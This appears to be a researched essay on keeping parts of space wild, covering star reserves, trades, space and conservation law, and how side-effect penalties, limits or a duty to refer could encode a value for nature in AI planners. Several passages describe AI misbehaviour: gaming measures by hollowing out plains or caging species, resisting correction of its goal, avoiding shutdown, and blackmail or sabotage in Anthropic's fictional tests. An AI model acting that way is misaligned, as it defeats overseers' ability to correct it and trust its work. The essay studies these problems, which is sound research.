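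Bostrom had already suggested a much larger reserve in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As Baum and Owe report, he proposed turning almost all of the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, while keeping the Milky Way for humans and other life from Earth. But the galaxy would be set aside for its inhabitants' use, so its stars would remain wild only if the inhabitants chose not to convert them.

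### One star, counted two ways

The losses from these reserves look small because the reserves' supporters compare them with the whole. Bostrom's supercluster has about 10^13 stars, so on a linear view, sparing one loses only one ten-trillionth of the total. Yet on his estimate for biological humans, each star could support 10^10 people at a time, which is more than are alive today. If each life lasted a century, leaving that star alone for a billion years would forgo 10^17 lives.

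| What stays unconverted | Share of the supercluster's stars | People it could have supported at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One star | One in ten trillion | 10^10 |
| One star in a million | One in a million | 10^17 |
| The Milky Way, at 10^11 stars | 1% | 10^21 |
| Seven eighths of all stars | 87.5% | 9 × 10^22 |

On a linear view, the last column measures the loss, because ten billion people count the same however many others exist. Someone who holds that view can't dismiss the loss just because the share is tiny. (The Solar System is a special case. Earth already supports over eight billion people, so on the biological estimate, sparing everything around it forgoes room for fewer than two billion more.)

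The share is still useful for deciding whether an agreement is worth making. Suppose rival groups might fight over the stars and lose them all. If people can reach only the supercluster, then on the linear view an agreement to spare one star is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than one in ten trillion. An agreement to spare the Milky Way would have to lower the chance by more than 1 percentage point. If people could reach 10^22 stars, one in 100 billion would be enough to justify sparing the Milky Way. The farther people can travel, the more stars the linear view can justify sparing for the same reduction in risk.

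### Trading places

Groups that want different places can often both do better by trading. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case in which most people want a future that fits common-sense ideas of a good life, while a smaller group wants to maximize total welfare. The first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy, so each gets nearly everything it wants.

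The same can work for preservation. Suppose preservationists assign 90 of 100 points to the Solar System and 10 to everything beyond it, while those who favor conversion assign 1 to the Solar System and 99 to everything beyond. If each side controls half of both regions and gains nothing from what the other does, each scores 50. If the preservationists trade their half of what lies beyond for the rest of the Solar System, they score 90 and the other side scores 99. The earlier bargain within a single uncertain agent offered a similar gain, but here the parties are real and can refuse.

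The trade stops working if preservationists care equally about every star. They would then also put 1 point on the Solar System and 99 beyond it. The two scores would add up to 100 however the sides divided the stars, so one side could gain only what the other lost. Forethought suggests that linear views may become more common as people grow very rich, because they will already have satisfied the wants that level off. That is a reason to bargain early. Elvis and Milligan also want to agree on limits before anyone has a large financial interest in exceeding them.

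People with different linear views may still be able to trade if they value different kinds of places. One group might want rocky planets to live on, while another wants to keep the most beautiful parts of the cosmos. Similar values can make trade harder. Forethought points out that two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. In the same way, Owe's followers would want to bring life to some of the same rocky planets that admirers of lifeless worlds would want to leave alone.

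Threats could also undo the gains from trade. In one of Forethought's examples, Alice doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, gives her resources. Similarly, somebody with no interest in Saturn's rings could announce a plan to dismantle them and demand payment to stop. This would be hard to distinguish from an honest offer by a company that wanted the ice. If people carried out even a small fraction of such threats, the damage could outweigh much of the gains, especially on views that give harms more weight than benefits. Forethought therefore thinks that preventing threats is worth considerable sacrifice.

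Some preservationists would object to conversion wherever it happened. In the example, neither side gained or lost from what the other did. Suppose instead that the preservationists count every star equally and lose as much from a converted star as they gain from a preserved one. They would refuse the swap, because it would leave them with 1 point for the Solar System and a loss of 99 for the rest, while an equal division would leave them at zero. Somebody who thinks most wild animals have bad lives might also object to a preserved Earth, however many galaxies they received in return.

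If whoever seizes a resource first keeps it, people who leave distant stars alone will have no claims to exchange for the places they love, however willing they are to trade. Forethought adds that a majority could ban what a minority values, or that power could end up with so few people that no one bargains for some views.

### What the law protects in 2026

No treaty among the major space powers sets aside any part of space as wilderness. More than 100 countries have ratified the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which forbids them to claim the Moon or a planet as national territory. Article 9 requires them to avoid "harmful contamination" and pay "due regard" to one another's interests. Scharping reports a space lawyer's view that much of the legal case for protecting the space environment rests on this article, and that nobody has meaningfully tested its wording.

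Attempts to go further have had little success. The 1979 Moon Agreement would require countries to prevent disruption of the Moon's environment, but no major spacefaring country has ratified it. The Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States introduced in 2020, treat mining as compatible with the ban on territorial claims. When Scharping wrote, 47 countries had signed them, but China and Russia had not. A UN working group on space resources is due to make recommendations in 2027.

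The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, publishes planetary protection guidelines for keeping Earth's microbes off other worlds and for handling samples brought back to Earth. They are stricter for a Mars lander than for a probe to an ordinary asteroid, because Mars might have life. They aren't legally binding in themselves, though space agencies generally follow them. Despite their name, the guidelines cover only contamination, so sterilized machinery could level a Martian canyon without breaking them.

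Antarctica has much stronger protection. The environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, which took effect in 1998, makes the continent a "natural reserve, devoted to peace and science" and bans all mineral activity except scientific research. It also lists Antarctica's intrinsic value among the things countries must consider when planning activities there. The ban has no end date. From 2048, any country with a vote under the treaty can call for a review, but countries could not lift the ban without a binding system for regulating mining. They agreed to this before anyone had opened a mine there, which supports Elvis and Milligan's case for acting early.

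For Earth as a whole, governments agreed in December 2022 to conserve 30% of land and sea by 2030, under a convention whose preamble recognizes the "intrinsic value of biological diversity". (The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified the convention, as Baum and Owe note.) The official 2024 assessment put protected land at 17.6%, according to IISD, a policy research institute. IUCN's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026) reported that 10.01% of the ocean was protected in April. Governments had promised to reach 10% by 2020, so they were six years late. If the space economy doubled every year, the one-eighth principle would give only three years' warning.

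Campaign for Nature's *30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026) finds that existing commitments could bring land much closer to 30% by 2030 but would bring the ocean to only about 12%. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) reports that countries meeting in Yerevan in October adopted a list of priorities for speeding up work on the 30% target and 22 others. According to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), the countries warned in their own review that they would miss the targets unless they acted much faster.

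Even meeting the 30% target would not guarantee that 30% of Earth was unconverted, because the target counts areas where people use natural resources sustainably. In the 2024 assessment, only 1.3% of the ocean lay in protected areas whose management had been assessed and reported.

Protection also depends on who controls a place. IUCN reports that the high seas cover over 60% of the ocean's surface and that only 1.66% of the high seas is protected. By these figures, more than a fifth of the waters under national control are protected. A treaty in force since January 2026 gives countries a way to create reserves on the high seas. Space has no equivalent of national waters, so any reserve there would need the kind of international agreement that has so far protected very little of the high seas.

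## How could a value for unconverted nature be written into an AI system?

Even if every country agreed to keep most of a moon as a reserve, somebody would still have to turn that agreement into instructions for the AI that plans the mines. If the instructions leave out the moon's wild parts, the AI treats them as worthless, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Designers could account for the wild parts by adding a term to the AI's objective, setting a fixed limit on the area it uses, penalizing side effects, or requiring it to refer irreversible choices to people.

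### Ten plains on a moon

Suppose the moon has ten equally rich plains. Mining a plain is irreversible and earns 8 units of profit at today's prices. The AI chooses the plan with the highest total score.

A term in the AI's objective can add points to its score for each plain left wild. If there are ten plains, and leaving one wild adds 12 points while mining it adds 8, the AI mines none. But if the price of metal rises until mining a plain adds 13, the AI mines all ten. Designers can limit this by making each loss count twice as much as the one before, so that the first subtracts 12 points, the second 24 and the tenth 6,144. If mining each plain then adds 800, the AI mines seven and leaves three.

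A fixed limit does not vary with price, so an AI allowed to mine at most two plains mines two whether each earns 8 or 800. If each earns 8, the AI mines two more plains than it would under the simple term. If each earns 800, the company has a strong reason to get the limit raised, and an AI searching for high-scoring plans may find a way to reach the metal under a third plain without technically using its surface.

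*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that fixed constraints work well if designers know exactly what an agent must avoid, but are too inflexible as a general rule. For example, an agent that may never do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette. The paper favors subtracting a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward. A suitable penalty would make the agent walk around a vase but still let it break the eggs.

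Their penalty depends on how many possible states of the world the AI can no longer reach. Each of the ten plains can be wild or mined, which gives the moon 2^10 = 1,024 possible states. Mining a plain rules out half of the states that are still reachable. If the penalty for ruling out every state is 100, the first plain adds 50, the second 25 and the tenth about 0.1. The total for all ten is 99.9, so the AI mines none if each plain earns 8 and all of them if each earns 10. It never stops partway, because each plain adds only half as much penalty as the one before. Most preservationists would want the penalty to rise with each plain instead, since they would most want to keep the last wild one.

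Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could weight some states more than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. Giving high weights to states with wild plains would solve the problem, but designers would then have to decide how much a wild plain is worth, as they would if they wrote a term for it into the objective.

An AI with a duty to refer must ask people for permission before converting each plain. It must ask whatever the price, but refusing costs those people a hundred times as much when the price is 800 as when it is 8.

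| Form | Plains mined at a profit of 8 each | At 40 each | At 800 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term of 12 per wild plain | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Term that doubles with each loss | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Limit of two plains | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Side-effect penalty | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Duty to refer | What people approve | What people approve | What people approve |

Designers can also combine a limit with an objective, and the result depends on which comes first. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which concerns harm to those in an AI's care, puts the limit on harm first and lets the AI pursue its own objective within it. It contrasts this with a method by Saisubramanian and colleagues that puts the assigned task first and reduces side effects only within a "slack", the loss of performance that designers allow. If the mining AI could give up 10% of the highest possible profit, it would spare one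 plain in ten and mine the other nine, however the profit from each plain compared with the damage from mining it.

A duty to refer is the only one of these forms that lets people consider a particular plain before losing it. It works only if the AI recognizes which choices are irreversible and asks about them. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents learned about reversibility from the order of events. An agent that often sees vases break and never sees one reassemble itself can learn that the breakage is permanent. Learning when to ask may be harder. In the paper's own tests, none of the small agents learned to ask when a task left it unclear which contact the user meant. An AI could also miss gradual damage, such as a road worn into a plain by ten thousand rover crossings, because a single crossing hardly seems worth asking about.

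### Counting the futures an agent closes off

In Krakovna and colleagues' method, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β × d(s; s′) at each step. Here s is the actual state of the world, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and β sets how heavily side effects count. Their measure d, called relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0),

where the sum covers all N possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. If that takes n steps, R is γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The measure therefore gives the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline, and ignores gains. In the moon example, γ was 1, so a state counted as fully reachable however long it took to reach.

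A lower γ makes slow recovery count as a partial loss. Suppose γ is 0.99 per year, and the agent could rebuild a demolished factory in two years but would need 300 years to regrow a cleared forest. Demolishing the factory lowers the reachability of the original state by 2%, while clearing the forest lowers it by 95%. The measure can therefore protect old forests more than buildings without any explicit mention of forests.

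However, this protection weakens as the agent becomes more capable. If it learned to rebuild the forest in two years, the loss from clearing it would also fall to 2%. Elliot would call the rebuilt forest a copy, but a method based only on the present state of the world cannot distinguish it from the original. An AI able to restore a mined plain grain by grain would face almost no penalty for mining it.

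Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalizes actions that change how well it could achieve them. The agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the task, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on extra goal i after taking action a, with later rewards counting for less. Dividing by the second sum keeps the scale of the goals from affecting the penalty, and λ sets the penalty's strength.

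The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this partly so that an agent would be penalized if it avoided being switched off and so became better able to pursue almost any goal. The same feature would discourage mining. A plain covered with smelters and robots would let the AI do far more than bare rock would, so the penalty could be large even if losing the rock affected none of the extra goals. The penalty might save the plain, but only because the mine would make the AI more powerful. As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* observes, attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. Those options needn't reflect anyone else's reasons for caring about a place.

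Researchers first tested these penalties in tiny grid worlds. In Krakovna and colleagues' Box test, the agent could take a short path that permanently pushed a box into a corner, or a slightly longer path that left the box movable. The agent took the longer path when the penalty was based on relative reachability or attainable utility. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed because it gave the maximum penalty for moving the box in any direction.

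Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their test. They also found that the agent never reached its main goal when λ was above 1. Reaching it earned 1 point but ended the game, which reduced the agent's prospects on every extra goal to zero and brought a penalty of λ, for a total of 1 − λ. If the main goal had been worth 100 points, the agent could have proceeded under the same formula with any λ below 100. So a penalty strong enough to stop a mine at today's prices may be too weak after prices rise, while a much stronger one may stop the AI from doing anything useful today.

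*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, tested a penalty meant to reduce side effects in SafeLife, a much larger game based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so an agent can disturb a pattern just by approaching it. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end with how they would have developed without the agent. In a task where new cells kept appearing, the penalized agent earned 111% of the ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. In a task that required removing red cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. The agent stopped moving when the penalty was strong enough.

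Recent work applies these ideas to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the extra goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts the penalty's strength after observing the results. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents whose favours to one another can damage the work of an absent team. Penalizing such harm reduced its rate from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours set up as traps, but the share of favours the agents did also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Like the absent team, a moon can't object, but a penalty for harming it would be harder to define. The researchers knew what counted as harm to the team, whereas people disagree about what counts as harm to a moon.

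### Compared with what?

The baseline affects whether an AI leaves natural change alone. If the baseline is the state of the world when the AI starts work, which is the obvious choice, natural processes count as damage. Krakovna and colleagues showed this with a conveyor belt that carries sushi to a hungry person. The agent could reach its goal without touching the sushi. With the starting state as the baseline, agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt, because once the person ate it, the agent could never return to a world that contained it.

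An AI that used the starting state as its baseline would gain by cutting down saplings in a meadow that is slowly becoming a forest, stopping a river from eroding its bank, or plugging a volcano on Io before fresh lava buried the old surface. Turner and colleagues tested a simple penalty for differences from the starting state in SafeLife. It protected the green cells well in the three tasks where nothing new grew by itself. In the task with spontaneous growth, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

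If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the AI done nothing, the AI isn't penalized for succession and erosion, because they would have happened anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that side-effect researchers commonly use this kind of inaction baseline. It fits the idea of letting nature take its course, but it creates other problems.

An AI that is penalized for deviating from what would have happened without it may undo its own good work. Suppose people ask it to save the last of a rare moss from a fungus. The moss would have died if the AI had done nothing, so its survival counts as a deviation. After collecting its reward for saving the moss, the AI could reduce the penalty by letting the fungus back in. Krakovna and colleagues' agent did something similar when it took a vase off a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back on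 the belt to break.

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had skipped only its latest action. The AI is then penalized once for each change and gains nothing by reversing it. To catch delayed damage, the method also predicts what would follow if the AI did nothing from that point on. But people sometimes want an agent to reverse what it did. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens a door to go shopping, which would let the wind knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the expected damage when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty, so the agent has no incentive to close it. A mining AI would likewise have no incentive to remove an access road after the mine closed.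 Lindner and colleagues consider the problem unsolved.

The inaction baseline also gives little protection against a race. If another company would have mined a plain anyway, the plain ends up mined in the baseline too, so the AI can mine it first at little or no penalty. Doing nothing may also be unsafe if the AI already runs something, such as a reactor at the mine or, in an example from Lindner and colleagues, a self-driving car on a highway. Designers could instead compare the AI's actions with what would happen if it always left decisions to a human, an idea from Vanessa Kosoy that *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes. This comparison would help only if the human made good decisions about the moon.

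These comparisons should work better on an airless moon than in a forest, because a small action in a complex living system can change thousands of later events. Lindner and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict all those differences may conclude that every action changes too much to be worth taking. A coarser description of the forest, such as its total tree cover, can help but might hide the loss of a rare moss.

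Side-effect penalties are useful for keeping an AI from breaking things by accident, but none of these baselines favours nature as such. Lindner and colleagues explain that the penalties rest on the assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves, so a large change is probably bad. The penalties therefore protect a factory, a car park or a polluted lake as well as a forest. If people asked the AI to remove an abandoned mine from one of the ten plains, it would be penalised for doing so, especially if nobody could rebuild the mine.

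### Passing the test without keeping the place wild

Designers who want to protect wildness directly need something the AI can measure. They might tell it to keep visible structures off a plain. The AI could then mine the metal underneath and leave a thin crust with the same view. Many people would still object, for the same reason they would object to hollowing out the Sphinx, an example Milligan gives.

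A species count would fail differently. Suppose a valley has 400 native species. An AI that brings in 100 garden plants while 60 native species die out raises the count to 440. If designers count only native species, the AI could keep a few of each in tanks and greenhouses. If they also require each population to live outdoors, the AI might feed, breed and treat them all, as in the forest where small repairs gradually replaced nearly everything.

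Adding more measures makes cheating harder, but measuring a place's current state can't fully capture its wildness. Two valleys can look identical even if one developed by itself and an AI rebuilt the other last year. To distinguish them, the objective has to account for what the AI did as well as what is there now. Designers could limit the number of times the AI intervenes, but then it might make one enormous intervention or build other machines to do the work. A better rule would count effects on the place from any machine the AI builds or directs. It would still need exceptions, for example to let the AI remove its own pollution.

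### Teaching the reasons

Designers could also train an AI on principles written in ordinary language. One principle might be that destroying a rare natural place requires a strong reason, even if nobody has asked the AI to protect it. This avoids relying on a single measure that the AI could exploit, but the AI has to judge whether a profit of 800 is a strong reason. Its training might also cover forests and rivers but not moons.

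The best evidence on whether such training carries over to new situations comes from a different subject. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models in fictional situations where an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar situations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

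Training on a small set of conversations in which an AI advised users about their own dilemmas, but never had to act itself, matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment than the models trained on situations like the test. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's written principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. Improvements from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

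For nature, these results suggest teaching an AI to explain why a place might be worth keeping, using varied cases, rather than training it on the exact situations used to test it. A model trained only on forest dilemmas might pass every forest test and still be willing to strip-mine the moon. A fair test would train the model on advice about roads and dams, then ask it to plan a profitable lunar mine, using a prompt that doesn't mention nature. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test anything like this. In HarvestBench, most of the models that reasoned before answering spared animals only when their instructions mentioned morality, which is a reason for caution.

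Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the fictional AI had a name other than Claude. That matters because a mining company might well give its system a different name. The researchers caution that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods carried over to some tests, but it suggests that designers shouldn't assume a concern for forests will extend to moons. Lindsey also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so an AI's written explanation for sparing a plain may become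 weaker evidence of why it did so.

### Who may change the rule?

Whatever form the value takes, designers must decide whether later people can change it. A permanent rule would still protect the plains if the price of metal rose, but it would also prevent people from correcting today's mistakes. The figure of 12 per plain and the limit of two were both guesses. If explorers later found microbes under the ice, people might want to lower the limit to zero.

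An AI might also resist the change. If it cares only about its present goal, it will usually achieve less of that goal by letting people replace it. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent with an incentive to preserve its reward function, and proves that a particular design remains corrigible, or open to correction by people, in a broad range of simplified worlds. Turner and colleagues had the related aim of letting designers correct an agent's objective before the agent did something that made the correction useless.

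The right to revise the rule favors conversion, because only conversion is permanent. Suppose each generation has a 2% chance of lifting the protection. The chance that it survives 50 generations is 0.98^50, or about 36%. If lifting it required approval from two generations in a row, and their decisions were independent, the chance of survival would be about 98%. Real generations influence each other, so the true figure would be lower, but the delay would still give people time to notice a bad decision.

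This supports a rule that people can tighten quickly but loosen only slowly. Supporters of conversion could fairly object that such a rule builds in a preference for leaving things alone. Little is lost by waiting to convert one moon. On Bostrom's view, the risk that people never loosen the rule matters much more when it covers every galaxy within reach, so a procedure that suits a moon may be too strict at that scale.

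It is also unclear who should be able to revise such a value. The company that builds the AI can choose its weights and written principles, but that doesn't give the company the right to decide what happens to a moon. If its AI refused to plan a mine that most of the world had approved, the company would be imposing its view of nature on everyone. But if the AI mined every plain because one customer asked, the company would be helping that customer impose a different view, and nobody could reverse the result. Making the AI pause and refer the decision to others requires less authority than settling it permanently, because a pause leaves both choices open.

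But if an AI must refer the question to someone, the rule has to specify whom. The mine's owner would gain from saying yes, and the engineers who trained the AI may know nothing about the moon. An international body could represent more people, but it might be slow or vulnerable to pressure from rich countries. Under existing national licensing systems, a single government could decide, even though no government is allowed to claim the moon.
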